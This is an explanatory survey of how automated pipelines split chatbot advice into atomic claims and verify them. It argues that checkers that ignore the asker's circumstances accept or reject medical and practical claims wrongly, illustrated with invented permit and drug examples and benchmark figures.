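# Verifying advice claims whose truth depends on the user's circumstances

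## How claims are checked, and why the asker's circumstances matter

Automated fact-checking uses software to decide whether the statements in a text are true. Much of the recent work concerns text from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. People ask these programs about drug doses, court deadlines, benefits and savings, and the answers mix true and false statements in the same fluent prose. One answer can contain dozens of statements, too many for experts to check by hand at scale, so researchers have built pipelines in which other models check them.

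Advice is harder to check than an encyclopedia entry because many of its statements hold only for some people. A dose may be right only for adults over 50 kg, or a deadline may apply only when no federal agency is a party to the lawsuit. Such a restriction is a scope condition, and the facts about the asker that bear on it (age, weight, illness, place, date, income, the stage of a lawsuit) are the user context. A checker without the user context can accept a statement that is true for most people but false for the person who asked.

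### The standard pipeline

In an invented example, a plumber writes to a chatbot, "I have a business parking permit. When does it run out?" The chatbot answers, "You can renew your parking permit on the council's website. It runs out on 31 March, and late renewal costs £40." Of the 1,000 permits the council has issued, the 800 household permits run out on 31 March and the 200 business permits on 31 January.

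The first step is decomposition, in which a language model splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that each make one checkable assertion. This answer has three, about the website, the date and the fee. In the next step, decontextualization, a model rewrites each claim so that a reader can understand it without the rest of the answer. For example, "It runs out on 31 March" becomes "The parking permit runs out on 31 March". A search program then looks for evidence and finds the council's main permit page, which gives 31 March. The verifier, usually another language model, compares each claim with the evidence and returns a verdict. The answer's score is the share of its claims that the evidence supports. Here all three claims pass and the answer scores 100%, even though the plumber who relies on it renews two months late.

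*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes the sequence in formal notation that has no symbol for the asker. A decomposer splits each sentence into subclaims *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, a retrieval module returns a set of evidence *E*ᵢ for each subclaim, and a verifier uses the evidence to label the claim "supported" or "not supported". An aggregation step then combines the verdicts.

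The design goes back to Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, who wanted a finer measure than a single true-or-false label for a whole text. Even one sentence was often too coarse a unit: about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, had annotators break the biographies into atomic facts, and had other annotators check each relevant fact against English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine, 71.5%. For a response *y* with atomic facts *A_y* and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

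$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbf{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,],$$

and a model's FActScore is the average of *f(y)* over the prompts that it answers.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version. It retrieves passages from Wikipedia, places them before the atomic fact, adds "True or False?" and uses a language model's reply as the verdict. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. These scores are averages, in which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out, so a close match doesn't show that the verdict on any one claim is right, which is what someone acting on that claim needs. Min and colleagues note that the estimator is imperfect on individual facts.

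Later systems keep the design but change its parts. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator of 2024, added the self-contained rewriting, a relevance check and Google Search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) checks only claims that evidence could plausibly settle. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a faster successor that extracts and verifies claims in roughly one model pass. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses a third verdict, "Not known", for claims that the evidence neither confirms nor refutes.

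FActScore rests on three stated assumptions: whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, every fact carries equal weight, and the source does not contradict itself. Biographies satisfy these assumptions reasonably well, but advice strains all three. Whether the council's website supports "31 March" depends on whose permit it is. The expiry date counts no more toward the score than the remark about renewing online. And a source that gives 31 March on one page and 31 January on another seems to contradict itself until the reader matches each date to its kind of permit. Min and colleagues themselves warn that the measure does not suit facts that are nuanced, open-ended or debatable.

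### Where the asker's facts drop out

The prompt in the FActScore experiments was "Tell me a bio of" followed by a name. The correct answer to such a prompt, such as the dates of a queen's reign, does not depend on who asks, so a pipeline built for that task did not need to pass facts about the asker from one step to the next. *MedScore* (Huang, DeLucia and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with medicine, where answers contain many hypotheticals, instructions and statements that depend on the patient's condition.

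*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a simplified SAFE could catch errors in medical answers that other grading methods had missed. The first of its published prompts includes the patient's question, but the model must replace vague references with names from the answer and add nothing that the answer lacks. A fact stated only in the question therefore cannot enter a claim.

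The same prompt then requires claims in a general form. In its example, "Keep this 80-year-old NPO until stroke risk is cleared" (NPO means nothing by mouth) becomes a claim about any patient with a suspected TIA, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain. The rewritten claim keeps the diagnosis but drops the age. The pipeline labels statements that only describe the patient "context" and does not check them. The search prompt then contains only the claim, and the verdict prompt only the claim and the evidence, so neither includes the question.

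There is a sound reason for leaving the patient's details out of extracted claims. A medical website can confirm a general statement about suspected TIAs but not that a particular patient is 80, and a search engine handles the general statement much better. The drawback is that the verifier can overlook a missed contraindication, an error type that Farrow and colleagues themselves list and illustrate with advice to take isotretinoin during pregnancy. (Isotretinoin is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.) Suppose only the question mentions the pregnancy, and the answer reads "isotretinoin is an effective treatment for severe acne". The extracted claim is true, the evidence supports it, and the verifier is given nothing that could change its verdict.

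On 380 pairs of answers, each an original and a copy with one planted error, the pipeline extracted the planted error as a checkable claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged 87.5% of those as unsupported. It did especially well on fabricated evidence, wrong doses and added diagnoses. A fabricated study is fabricated no matter who asks, so catching one is little evidence that the pipeline can catch errors that depend on the patient. The pipeline also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had independently verified the originals, so those flags could be false alarms or real errors.

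Leaving the question out of the verifier's input is a design choice. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), for example, the verifier that labels claims for calibration and evaluation receives the original question along with a reference answer, the evidence and the claim.

*V(c)* is the verdict on a claim *c* by itself (context-blind checking), and *V(c, k)* is the verdict on the same claim given a context *k* (context-aware checking). The verifier may also have evidence in either case. *MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical fact-checking, used both kinds of checking. Its claim-only prompt contains only the claim, while its full-context prompt adds the user's question and the whole answer.

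A context-blind verifier cannot give every asker the right verdict when a claim is true for some and false for others. The claim "The parking permit runs out on 31 March" is false for the plumber, *k*₁, and true for a neighbour with a household permit, *k*₂. *V(c)* receives the same input for both, so its verdict is wrong for one of them. A stronger model or a better search engine does not change this. Either the verifier must receive *k*, or the claim must include the relevant part of *k*. For example, even a context-blind verifier can reject "A business parking permit runs out on 31 March".

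Supplying the context is still not enough, because context can be used either to settle what a claim means or to settle whether the claim, once understood, is right for the asker. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) covers the first use, writing *I(c | x, r)* for the meaning of a claim *c* given the prompt *x* and the response *r*. Its example is a sentence about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. If the word "footballer" is left out, evidence about another woman of the same name may seem to support the sentence. The full-context prompt in Iqbal and colleagues also calls mainly for the first use. It tells the verifier to use the answer only to interpret the claim, and then to decide whether the claim is medically correct "in the real world". A verifier could follow that instruction exactly, with the patient's whole history in view, and still judge the claim as a general statement.

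### What "true in general" can mean

"True in general" can mean at least three things, and people switch between them without noticing. A claim may be true for everyone in the group it describes, for most of them, or for at least one of them. Two claims about the invented council's permits can serve as examples, leaving aside who is asking.

| Reading | "The permit runs out on 31 March" | "The permit runs out on 31 January" |
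|---|---|---|
| True for everyone | False | False |
| True for most people | True (800 of 1,000) | False (200 of 1,000) |
| True for someone | True | True |

Each reading gives a different pair of verdicts on the same facts. Prompting a model to check only whether a claim is "true" leaves the choice of reading to the model.

In practice, claims tend to be read as being about most people. Iqbal and colleagues also built a verifier that searches for evidence, and they prompt it to judge each statement as a general medical one, not by whether it applies to the patient described, and to ignore generalisations with rare exceptions. In other pipelines, the reading depends on the sources. Farrow and colleagues prompt for a verdict on whether the evidence states or directly implies the claim, so if a leaflet states a rule for the typical patient without saying so, a claim that repeats the rule passes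 with the same unstated limit.

A claim can be true or false in general and true or false for the asker, which gives four combinations. In the table, "true in general" means true for most people, and the asker is the plumber.

| | True for the asker | False for the asker |
|---|---|---|
| True in general | "Late renewal costs £40." | "The permit runs out on 31 March." Accepting this is the applicability error. |
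| False in general | "The permit runs out on 31 January." False as a general statement but right for this person. | "The permit runs out on 30 June." |

A context-blind verifier that judges general truth perfectly gets the two matching cells right and the two mismatched cells wrong. In the applicability error, it accepts a date that will cost the plumber £40. In the opposite mismatch, it rejects the one date the plumber needs, so a system that deletes or corrects rejected claims would make a good answer worse. This second error is easier to overlook because strict checking seems safe.

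In medicine, for example, the annotation guidelines of Iqbal and colleagues discuss the claim that starting clozapine, an antipsychotic usually reserved for patients who haven't responded to other drugs, requires a two-week trial. An annotator may mark the claim true in general, if a short first trial is medically reasonable, but false for a patient with treatment-resistant schizophrenia who needs a longer one. The guidelines also allow a claim to be false in general but true for a particular patient.

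Which errors are possible depends on what "in general" means. If it means "for everyone", the applicability error cannot occur, because a claim that holds for all permit holders holds for the plumber, but the verifier must reject both dates and much other sound advice. If it means "for someone", the opposite mismatch cannot occur, because a claim that is false for every permit holder is false for the plumber, but the verifier accepts both dates for everybody. If it means "for most people", both mismatches are possible, and accepting 31 March is wrong for 200 holders in 1,000. A verifier tested on questions from all permit holders would look 80% accurate on this claim while giving every business that asked the wrong verdict.

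### The three parts of an applied claim

Suppose the chatbot had told the plumber, "Your permit runs out on 31 January." This is an applied claim, a statement about one person that depends on a rule, and a checker has three things to examine.

Checking a claim that depends on the asker's circumstances involves three things. The first is the general rule, such as that business permits expire on 31 January. The second is the asker's facts, such as that the asker is a plumber who holds a business permit. The third is coverage, which is whether those facts meet the rule's scope condition. In symbols, the rule is that for every *x*, if *S(x)* then *R(x)*, where *S* is the scope condition and *R* the result. The asker *a* has supplied facts *F(a)*, and the conclusion *R(a)* follows only if *F(a)* establishes *S(a)*.

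Each part can fail while the other two hold, and each needs its own evidence. The rule may be out of date, which a search of the council's website can reveal. The facts may be wrong because the answer rests on a misreading of the question, such as treating a business permit as a household one. This can be checked against the question itself. Coverage may fail even when the rule and the facts are both correct. For example, the council may count a permit as a business permit only if the van is registered to a company, and the plumber may have registered it privately. Checking coverage requires the council's definition, the plumber's details and reasoning from one to the other. If the plumber never mentioned the registration, the verdict should be undetermined.

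The standard pipeline checks the rule but usually sets the asker's facts aside. Farrow and colleagues label these facts "context", and Huang and colleagues class statements such as "you are experiencing pain" as unverifiable because no external corpus can confirm them. That is correct for external sources, but comparing the answer with the question would often show whether it repeated the asker's facts accurately. Coverage, meaning whether the rule applies to the asker, gets the least attention because a claim in general form no longer mentions the asker.

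*Verifiable by Construction* (2026) addresses part of the coverage problem by examining whether quotations from sources support clinical claims. One of its error labels, "scope inflation", applies when a claim widens the population in the quotation, for instance from a subgroup to everyone. Another, "unsupported addition", applies when a claim replaces the source's condition with one that the quotation never addresses. Neither label compares the source with the person asking, but both protect the information needed for that comparison, since a verifier cannot test whether a condition covers the plumber if an earlier step has removed the condition from the claim.

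## Keeping or dropping conditions when a medical answer is split into claims

A language model that splits "If you are pregnant, avoid isotretinoin" into the shortest possible claims may return "You are pregnant" and "You should avoid isotretinoin". The original sentence asserts neither, because it makes the advice conditional on pregnancy. For a man whose severe acne the drug would help, the original sentence is true but both claims are false.

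Losing a condition can also let bad advice pass verification. "You can take isotretinoin for severe acne unless you are pregnant" may become "People with severe acne can take isotretinoin". Plenty of evidence supports the shortened claim, but it is false for a pregnant asker. If the splitter keeps "unless they are pregnant" in the claim, a verifier can use a drug label to confirm it, and a later step can compare the condition with the asker's facts.

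### Seven kinds of faulty claim

Huang and colleagues built their splitter, MedScore, after seeing how existing ones handled such sentences. They used two sets of medical answers. For AskDocsAI, they took 300 questions from Reddit's r/AskDocs forum, where verified doctors reply, and had a Llama model rewrite each doctor's reply as a friendlier chatbot answer with no new medical advice. PUMA is an existing set of 10,067 answers that ordinary users wrote to 3,195 health questions on Yahoo! Answers. When they ran the FActScore splitting prompt on sentences from both sets, they got many claims that no verifier could sensibly judge, and they sorted the faults into seven kinds.

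| Fault | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | The claim reports a conversation, a feeling or a courtesy | "The question is considered cute" |
| Hallucinated | The claim adds to the sentence or distorts it | "You may have additional questions or concerns", from an offer to help *if* the patient has any |
| Incomplete | The claim loses a condition or modifier | "Individuals may still be able to conceive", from a sentence about people told they have low fertility |
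| Incorrectly structured | The claim is an order or sits inside "they said that" | "Keep the splint on" |
| Context-dependent | The claim needs text from elsewhere to be understood | "If you stop doing these exercises, they won't be effective" |
| Redundant | The claim repeats another with small changes | "They wanted to remind you not to worry too much", beside a fuller version |
| Omitted | Checkable content yields no claim | An informative answer from which the splitter extracts nothing |

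One AskDocs sentence says that the doctors may suggest a specialist if the tests the patient wants are rare or uncommon. Splitting it with the FActScore prompt produced "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist". Huang and colleagues find a hallucination, a vague reference and an omitted condition among these claims. As in the pregnancy example, the claims present the condition as a fact and omit it from the recommendation.

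Condition-omission and context-dependence both leave a claim without information it needs, but the repairs differ. Under the annotation guide, a claim is incomplete when it lacks a condition that was in the original sentence, so the splitter only has to copy that condition into the claim. A context-dependent claim needs information from outside that sentence, such as which exercises the doctor meant. Neither label covers a fact that only the asker mentioned. "Isotretinoin is an effective treatment for severe acne" would therefore count as valid even when the question came from a pregnant woman, because the original sentence contained no condition.

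### What MedScore keeps

MedScore gives GPT-4o-mini one sentence at a time, along with the surrounding answer, a set of rules and eight worked examples. One rule requires that facts stay "situated within conditions in the sentence". Others require the model to rewrite commands as statements and drop phrases such as "your doctor suggests". If the sentence mentions an overly specific person, such as "your partner", the model must substitute a general phrase and add conditions from the context.

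In the worked example for the AskDocs sentence, the claim becomes "If the tests are rare or uncommon, seeing a specialist is helpful". This keeps the condition but changes "may recommend" to the stronger "is helpful". Another worked example starts from advice to become more active gradually once soreness after surgery begins to subside. One of its example claims, "People with soreness should start with small steps", leaves out both the surgery and the wait for soreness to subside, even though the examples are meant to teach the model to keep conditions.

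The comparison on AskDocsAI with two earlier splitters, FActScore's and VeriScore's, gave these results. The first two rows cover all 300 answers, and the other rows come from hand-labelling the claims in three of those answers. A claim can have more than one fault.

| | FActScore | MedScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 28.6 | 13.6 | 3.9 |
| Answers yielding no claim | 0% | 0% | 14.7% |
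| Claims labelled by hand | 75 | 39 | 10 |
| Valid | 14 (18.7%) | 28 (71.8%) | 9 (90%) |
| Incomplete | 17 (22.7%) | 4 (10.3%) | 0 |
| Context-dependent | 21 (28%) | 0 | 0 |

VeriScore has the highest share of valid claims because it extracts so few, while MedScore finds about three times as many valid claims. The gap between 18.7% and 71.8% is wide, but it comes from only three answers, which two of the authors labelled with moderately good agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect). Four of 39 claims were incomplete, so the instruction to keep conditions sometimes fails, but the sample is too small to estimate how often.

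On PUMA, where the answers are shorter and full of slang, VeriScore extracted no claims from 53.7% of the answers and MedScore extracted none from 10.1%. Huang and colleagues also measured how many claims followed from passages that annotators had marked as causes, suggestions or information. With a penalty for extracting nothing from an answer that contained such passages, MedScore scored 63.4%, FActScore 60.1% and VeriScore 47.5%. This measure doesn't show whether the extracted claims keep their conditions, because a passage that contains a condition can also entail a vaguer claim that leaves it out.

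The splitter had a large effect on the scores. With GPT-4o's own knowledge as the source of truth, the same 300 chatbot answers scored 32.0% when split by FActScore, 70.5% with MedScore and 81.9% with VeriScore. When checked against a collection of medical literature, they scored 45.3%, 63.0% and 65.2%, respectively. Huang and colleagues read the verdicts from the literature check and found that when true claims failed, it was mostly because no retrieved passage addressed them. False claims passed when they were so general that they resembled many documents, typically because they were incomplete or context-dependent. Adding detail to a claim therefore makes a matching passage harder to find, but removing detail makes the claim more likely to pass even if it is false.

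For AskDocsAI, the splitter received only the answer as context, while for PUMA it also received the user's question. In one PUMA example, someone with a temperature of 102.0 asked for a home remedy, and another user suggested a lukewarm bath with rubbing alcohol in the water. MedScore's first claim was "Bathing in lukewarm water is a suggested method for managing a fever". The word "fever" came from the question, since the answer never uses it. But the splitter didn't use the question for the second claim, "Rubbing alcohol can be added to lukewarm water", which is true whether or not the bath is safe for someone with a fever. Huang and colleagues count both claims as valid. The verifier receives only the claim and the evidence, so it could not restore the missing condition.

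### Enough context to be clear, and no more

Gunjal and Durrett set two demands for a rewritten claim, which they call decontextuality and minimality. Let *c* be a claim from a response *r* to a prompt *x*, and *m* a rewritten version of it. Decontextuality requires that *m*, read alone, has the meaning that *c* had in its place, *I(c | x, r)*. Minimality chooses among the set *M* of rewrites that achieve this. If *E(m)* is the set of documents that fully support *m*, the best rewrite is

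$$m^*=\arg\max_{m\in M}|E(m)|.$$

The preferred claim is therefore the one that the most documents can confirm. "Rugby player" is a better way to identify a man called Jason Martin than "former player for North Queensland Cowboys", because more documents about him will mention the sport than the club. A claim that meets both demands is called a "molecular fact".

Too much context harms the check because one wrong or unconfirmed detail can make a claim fail even when its main point is right, and the verdict doesn't show which part failed. Gunjal and Durrett tested this on 812 claims from ChatGPT answers. They rewrote the claims' atomic facts with two existing prompts, found rewrites that included a second fact, and generated evidence that supported everything except that second fact. After checking the flagged cases by hand, they found that the prompt from SAFE had added needless information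 that made the claim fail in 1.7% of cases, while a simpler prompt had done so in 9.6%.

Too little context causes the opposite error. On 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, a verifier was right about 68.7% of the bare atomic claims and 74.7% of the molecular ones. A verdict counted as right only if it matched the human verdict and used evidence about the right person. The simpler prompt did slightly better, at 76.2%, but in a hand-checked sample of 25 claims it had added too much context to 56%, against 24% for the molecular method. On unsupported claims, the molecular method was the most accurate of the four, but its accuracy was only 38.8%, so the verifier accepted most of these claims even with the person identified.

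Decontextuality requires a claim taken from "If you are pregnant, avoid isotretinoin" to keep the pregnancy condition, because the claim means something different without it. Minimality doesn't justify dropping the condition, since it only ranks rewrites that have kept the meaning. Gunjal and Durrett treat place in the same way, counting "In the US" as a necessary addition to "All taxes must be paid by April 15".

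A fact is harder to keep when it appears outside the sentence being rewritten. Suppose a woman writes in her question that she has severe acne and is pregnant, and the answer says "You can take isotretinoin." The definition includes the prompt, so "you" means her, and the rewrite has to describe her. In a biography, any detail that identifies the right person will do, and it makes sense to pick the best documented one. In advice, the choice of detail can change whether the claim is true. "A woman with severe acne" and "a pregnant woman" both describe the asker, but counting supporting documents would favour the first, under which the advice is true.

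Gunjal and Durrett's published procedure does not address this problem. One model call looks for a name that several people might share, and another adds a detail from the response, such as a profession or birth year. Their definition includes the user's prompt, but the procedure does not use it. They assume that only one entity in each claim is ambiguous, evaluate the method on English biographies, and leave other kinds of ambiguity to later work.

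### Sentences without a settled reading

Claimify, the splitter that Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) present in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, makes more use of the question by taking it as input along with the answer. A model first removes content that evidence could neither confirm nor refute. It then looks for unclear references, such as "they" or "next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. The model may resolve an ambiguity only if a group of readers, given the question and the surrounding text, would probably agree on the meaning.

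If the model judges that readers would not agree on what a sentence means, it labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and Claimify drops all of it, including the parts that were clear. This happened to between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences in 396 Microsoft Copilot answers, depending on the model. Dropping these sentences avoids giving verdicts on a guessed meaning, but in medical advice it can leave a warning unchecked. For example, in the invented sentence "Don't combine it with the other tablets, and never take more than eight a day," the daily limit goes unchecked if nothing shows which other tablets the writer meant.

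The label also differs from an undetermined verdict because it applies when readers cannot tell what a sentence means. "You can take isotretinoin" is clear, but it may still be wrong for the person reading it.

Claimify can add implied context in brackets to claims from the sentences it keeps. For example, if a user asks about celebrities' views on the Middle East and the answer contains "John has called for peace", Claimify may extract "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", taking both additions from the question. The same notation could add an asker's age or pregnancy to a claim and mark it as inferred, though the instructions are meant to make the meaning clear, not to test whether advice suits the asker.

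Metropolitansky and Larson also propose a test for missing context that suits advice better than asking whether a claim can stand alone. They retrieve evidence for a claim *c* and for *c*max, a version with as much context as possible. The missing context matters if the two verdicts differ. They argue that this often becomes apparent only after retrieving the evidence, so nobody can reliably judge it from the claim alone.

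The test needs to be changed for medical rules because it assumes that *c*max implies *c*, as "John supported regulation in a podcast about electric cars" implies "John supported regulation". Adding a condition to a rule usually reverses the implication. If everyone with severe acne can take isotretinoin, then men with severe acne can, but the rule for men does not imply the rule for everyone. Metropolitansky and Larson skip one check because they reason that evidence too weak to support *c* must also be too weak to support *c*max. But a trial in men could support the narrow rule without supporting the broad one, so advice still requires that check.

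### Writing claims about patients in general

The extraction prompt from Farrow and colleagues replaces the particular patient with a general description, so the 80-year-old in its example becomes "a patient with suspected TIA". The model must still keep every qualifier, hedge, number and threshold that the answer states about the medicine. MedScore also replaces individuals with general phrases, but its rule calls for including conditions from the context with those phrases.

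The prompt comes from a study of rubrics, the lists of criteria that models use to grade medical answers. Farrow and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from three medical benchmarks, then had another model insert one of 13 kinds of error into a copy of each answer. Automatic checks and a model judge screened the edits. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 pairs of original and altered answers. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

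The rubrics mostly missed the errors. On the benchmark HealthBench, the original scored higher than its damaged copy in 31.1% of pairs, the two tied in 57.7%, and the damaged copy scored higher in 11.2%. Ties rose to 76.6% on LiveMedBench and 89.2% on HealthBench Professional. The paired AUROC, which counts a tie as half a win for the original and equals 0.5 at chance, was 0.599, 0.544 and 0.516 on the three benchmarks, in that order.

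The claim-by-claim check, run on 380 of the tied HealthBench pairs, caught many of these errors. Two error types bear directly on lost conditions. For missed contraindications, the paper's percentages correspond to 26 of 29 planted errors extracted and flagged, and flags on 18 of the 29 originals. For overgeneralisation, where an answer extends a finding from one group to a wider one, they correspond to 25 of 36 planted errors and 23 of 36 originals. The paper's text and table describe the figure for originals differently (flags anywhere in the answer, or on the passage before the edit), so the differences between the planted-error and original figures are only a rough guide.

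The result for contraindications looks surprisingly good for a verifier that never receives the patient's details. Some of the edited answers may have named the patient's condition beside the drug, so that the claim included it. The verdict rule may also have helped, because it rejects any claim that the search results do not state or directly imply, which would also explain the many flags on the original answers. The published totals do not distinguish between these two explanations, so they are weak evidence that a verifier can catch contraindications from claims in general form.

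The results for overgeneralisation are more discouraging, because the check barely told damaged answers from originals. For example, if an answer turns a finding about severe, treatment-resistant depression into one about depression, the wider claim resembles much published text. When Farrow and colleagues added a rubric criterion that described overgeneralisation, the grader still found the error in only 1.4% of the 211 answers that contained it, compared with 56.8% of 44 answers for missed contraindications.

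They also tried to repeat the check with MedScore, but it produced about 170 claims per answer, compared with 36 from their own prompt, and verifying them all would have exceeded the budget.

### What each form hides in the TIA advice

A splitter can write the TIA advice to give nothing by mouth (NPO) as a claim about patients in general, or it can tie the claim to the patient's age, as in "An 80-year-old with suspected TIA is kept NPO until stroke risk is cleared". The cases below concern an invented woman and are not medical guidance.

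| What is true of the advice | General claim | Claim bound to age |
|---|---|---|
| It is wrong for everyone with a suspected TIA | Guidelines can expose the error | The verifier may reject it without showing whether the rule or the age was at fault |
| It is right for most patients but unsafe at 80 | Hides the error | Can expose the error if evidence covers that age |
| It is unsafe because she takes insulin, which only the question mentions | Hides the error | Hides the error |
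| She is 60, and the answer misread her age | Hides the error | Shows the wrong age, but only the question can correct it |
| It is right at 80 but wrong for most patients | Rejects good advice | Can accept the advice |

The case for general claims is strongest in the first row. Guidelines for suspected TIA are easier to find than guidelines for suspected TIA at exactly 80, and if the evidence contradicts the general rule, the reader knows what is wrong. Gunjal and Durrett's experiments support this preference, since extra details sometimes made claims fail when their main point was sound. Huang and colleagues also support it with their observation that when true claims failed, it was mostly for lack of a relevant passage.

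Binding the claim matters when the error arises from the patient's age or history, because better evidence for the general rule cannot expose an error that depends on her being 80. But binding helps only if the splitter picks the relevant fact, and in the third row age is the wrong one. Adding every fact from the question would include the insulin, but it would also make the claim so specific that no document supports it.

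A checker could keep both forms and compare their verdicts, much as Metropolitansky and Larson compare a claim with its fuller version. If the evidence supports the general rule but contradicts it at age 80, the checker can still easily trace the error to the age. If the evidence doesn't cover 80-year-olds, the bound claim should be marked undetermined. The prompt from Farrow and colleagues has no such verdict, and labels a claim "not supported" whether the evidence contradicts it or never addresses it.

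## Medical statements labelled both in general and for the patient

To test whether a checker can tell a claim that is true in general from one that is true for the patient, researchers need claims that people have judged both ways. Iqbal and colleagues built such a set, MedSNIP-Bench, from 276 chatbot answers to medical questions. They regrouped the 5,755 atomic claims in those answers into 2,524 larger units called snippets. Annotators labelled each snippet twice, once as a general medical statement and once for the patient in the question. Researchers can use these labels to estimate how often applicability errors occur in answers that nobody altered to contain them.

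### Where the claims came from

The answers and the labels on single claims come from an earlier study, *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models answer medical questions better when they receive retrieved medical texts. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered 200 questions, with and without retrieval. Half were short questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service, such as whether two cold remedies are safe together. The other half were practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, each with a paragraph about a patient (a clinical vignette). GPT-4o split the answers into statements, and nine residents and clinical fellows marked each statement true or false.

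These doctors saw the question, the whole answer and a reference answer. They marked a statement true if it agreed with the reference answer or if they could reasonably consider it accurate. The reference answer to a vignette is about one particular patient, so their labels don't measure only general truth. Agreement was moderate on 972 statements that two doctors judged independently, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.512 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

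Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4o remove statements that only rephrased the question, so the set is a poor test of whether an answer repeats the patient's facts correctly. VeriFact-BHC, a dataset for checking text about patients against their electronic health records, covers that task. It is available from PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data.

### From claims to snippets

Six annotators with backgrounds in biomedical language processing did the regrouping. For each answer, they first filled in a shared-context record, a list of named fields that applies to every snippet in it. For a vignette, the fields include age, sex, main complaint, medical history, medications, vital signs, earlier treatment and the correct answer. For a patient's short question, they are usually only the topic and the drugs. Annotators could add a field if a later snippet needed it.

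The record is a written form of the user context, but its main purpose is to make snippets readable on their own. An annotator uses it to replace "the patient" with "a 23-year-old male". It can also help a verifier recover details the snippet leaves out.

For each claim, annotators asked whether someone reading only that claim could check its medical correctness. If not, they merged it with the claims that supplied the missing information. The guidelines sort these decisions into six patterns.

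| Pattern | Snippets | Decision | Example or use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. List of properties | 1,008 | Merge | The age, weight and health factors that affect a safe dose |
| B. Causal or conditional chain | 225 | Merge | A negative hepatitis A test doesn't rule out past infection, because the antibodies may no longer be detectable |
| C. Conclusion with its premises | 321 | Merge | "Option B is the correct answer", with the treatment that option B names |
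| D. Standalone fact | 617 | Keep separate | A definition of a test result |
| E. Change of topic | 39 | Keep separate | A drug's composition, followed by the risk of overdose |
| F. Distinct facts on one subject | 314 | Keep separate | Two unrelated facts about one drug |

One worked example for pattern B comes from an answer about a 23-year-old man with treatment-resistant schizophrenia. The splitter produced the claim "Patients must have failed at least one conventional antipsychotic", which omits the treatment that this is required for. Another claim in the answer is that doctors generally reserve clozapine for people who have not responded to at least two other antipsychotics. Merging the two claims makes the requirement a condition for taking clozapine, which a verifier can look up.

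The annotators could see the doctors' verdict on every claim while they marked out the snippets, and the guidelines advise keeping a false claim apart from true neighbours so that it doesn't contaminate them. The snippet boundaries therefore contain some information about which claims are false, which an automatic splitter would not have.

### Two labels for one statement about clozapine

The guidelines' example of differing labels comes from the same schizophrenia vignette. The statement that starting clozapine requires a two-week trial may be true in general but false for this man, and anyone relying on the general label could stop the drug too early.

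The general label in this example depends on a generous reading, because the statement says two weeks are *required*, not just medically reasonable. An annotator who took "requires" literally might also call it false in general, and then the two labels would agree. The example also comes from the instructions to annotators, not from the finished data.

Rewriting a snippet can also remove the difference between its two labels. Suppose an annotator changes the snippet to "In a 23-year-old man with treatment-resistant schizophrenia, starting clozapine requires a two-week trial." If two weeks are too short for him, the statement is false under both labels. So the number of snippets whose labels differ depends partly on how many of the patient's facts the annotators wrote into the text, and the guidelines encourage them to make each snippet self-contained.

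In the guidelines, "context" means the information in the question and in earlier statements of the same answer, so it covers more than the patient. A snippet can therefore be false alone and true in context simply because an earlier sentence explains what it refers to.

### How often the labels differ, and in which direction

The two labels differ for 124 snippets (4.9%). Iqbal and colleagues describe these as statements that are true in general but wrong for the patient, and find them concentrated in the vignettes. However, the false rates suggest that most of the differences run the other way, since 13.6% of snippets are false in general but only 10.5% are false for the patient. If most of the 124 fit their description, the rate for the patient would be higher than the general rate.

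The published figures are enough to estimate how many snippets differ in each direction. The following is arithmetic from those figures, not a count that the study reports, and it is valid only if every label is either true or false. The rates for the two kinds of question imply that 344 snippets are false in general and 264 are false for the patient. Let *x* be the number that are false in general but true for the patient, and *y* the number that are true in general but false for the patient. Then

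$$x+y=124,\qquad x-y=344-264=80,$$

so *x* = 102 and *y* = 22.

| | True for the patient | False for the patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True in general | 2,158 | 22 | 2,180 |
| False in general | 102 | 242 | 344 |
| Total | 2,260 | 264 | 2,524 |

On this estimate, roughly 20 to 25 snippets, a little under 1% of the set, would produce an applicability error if a verifier accepted them as generally true. The opposite mismatch, where a context-blind verifier rejects something that is right for the patient, is four to five times as common.

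The condition about binary labels matters because, under the guidelines, annotators can also label a snippet "Ambiguous" when they cannot tell whether it is correct. If the 124 include pairs with one ambiguous label, 22 is an upper limit. If the 124 exclude such pairs, the true figure could be higher or lower.

Some of the 102 are probably statements that suit this patient and few others. "The next step is to start clozapine" would be bad general advice about schizophrenia, since most patients should try other drugs first, but it can be right for a man who has already tried those drugs without success. Others may have nothing to do with the patient's circumstances. Among the short consumer questions, 135 snippets are false in general and 100 are false in context, so at least 35 of the 124 differences come from these questions (again assuming binary labels). Many of them give no age, illness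 or history. In such cases the context probably clarified what the snippet meant rather than adding a fact about the person.

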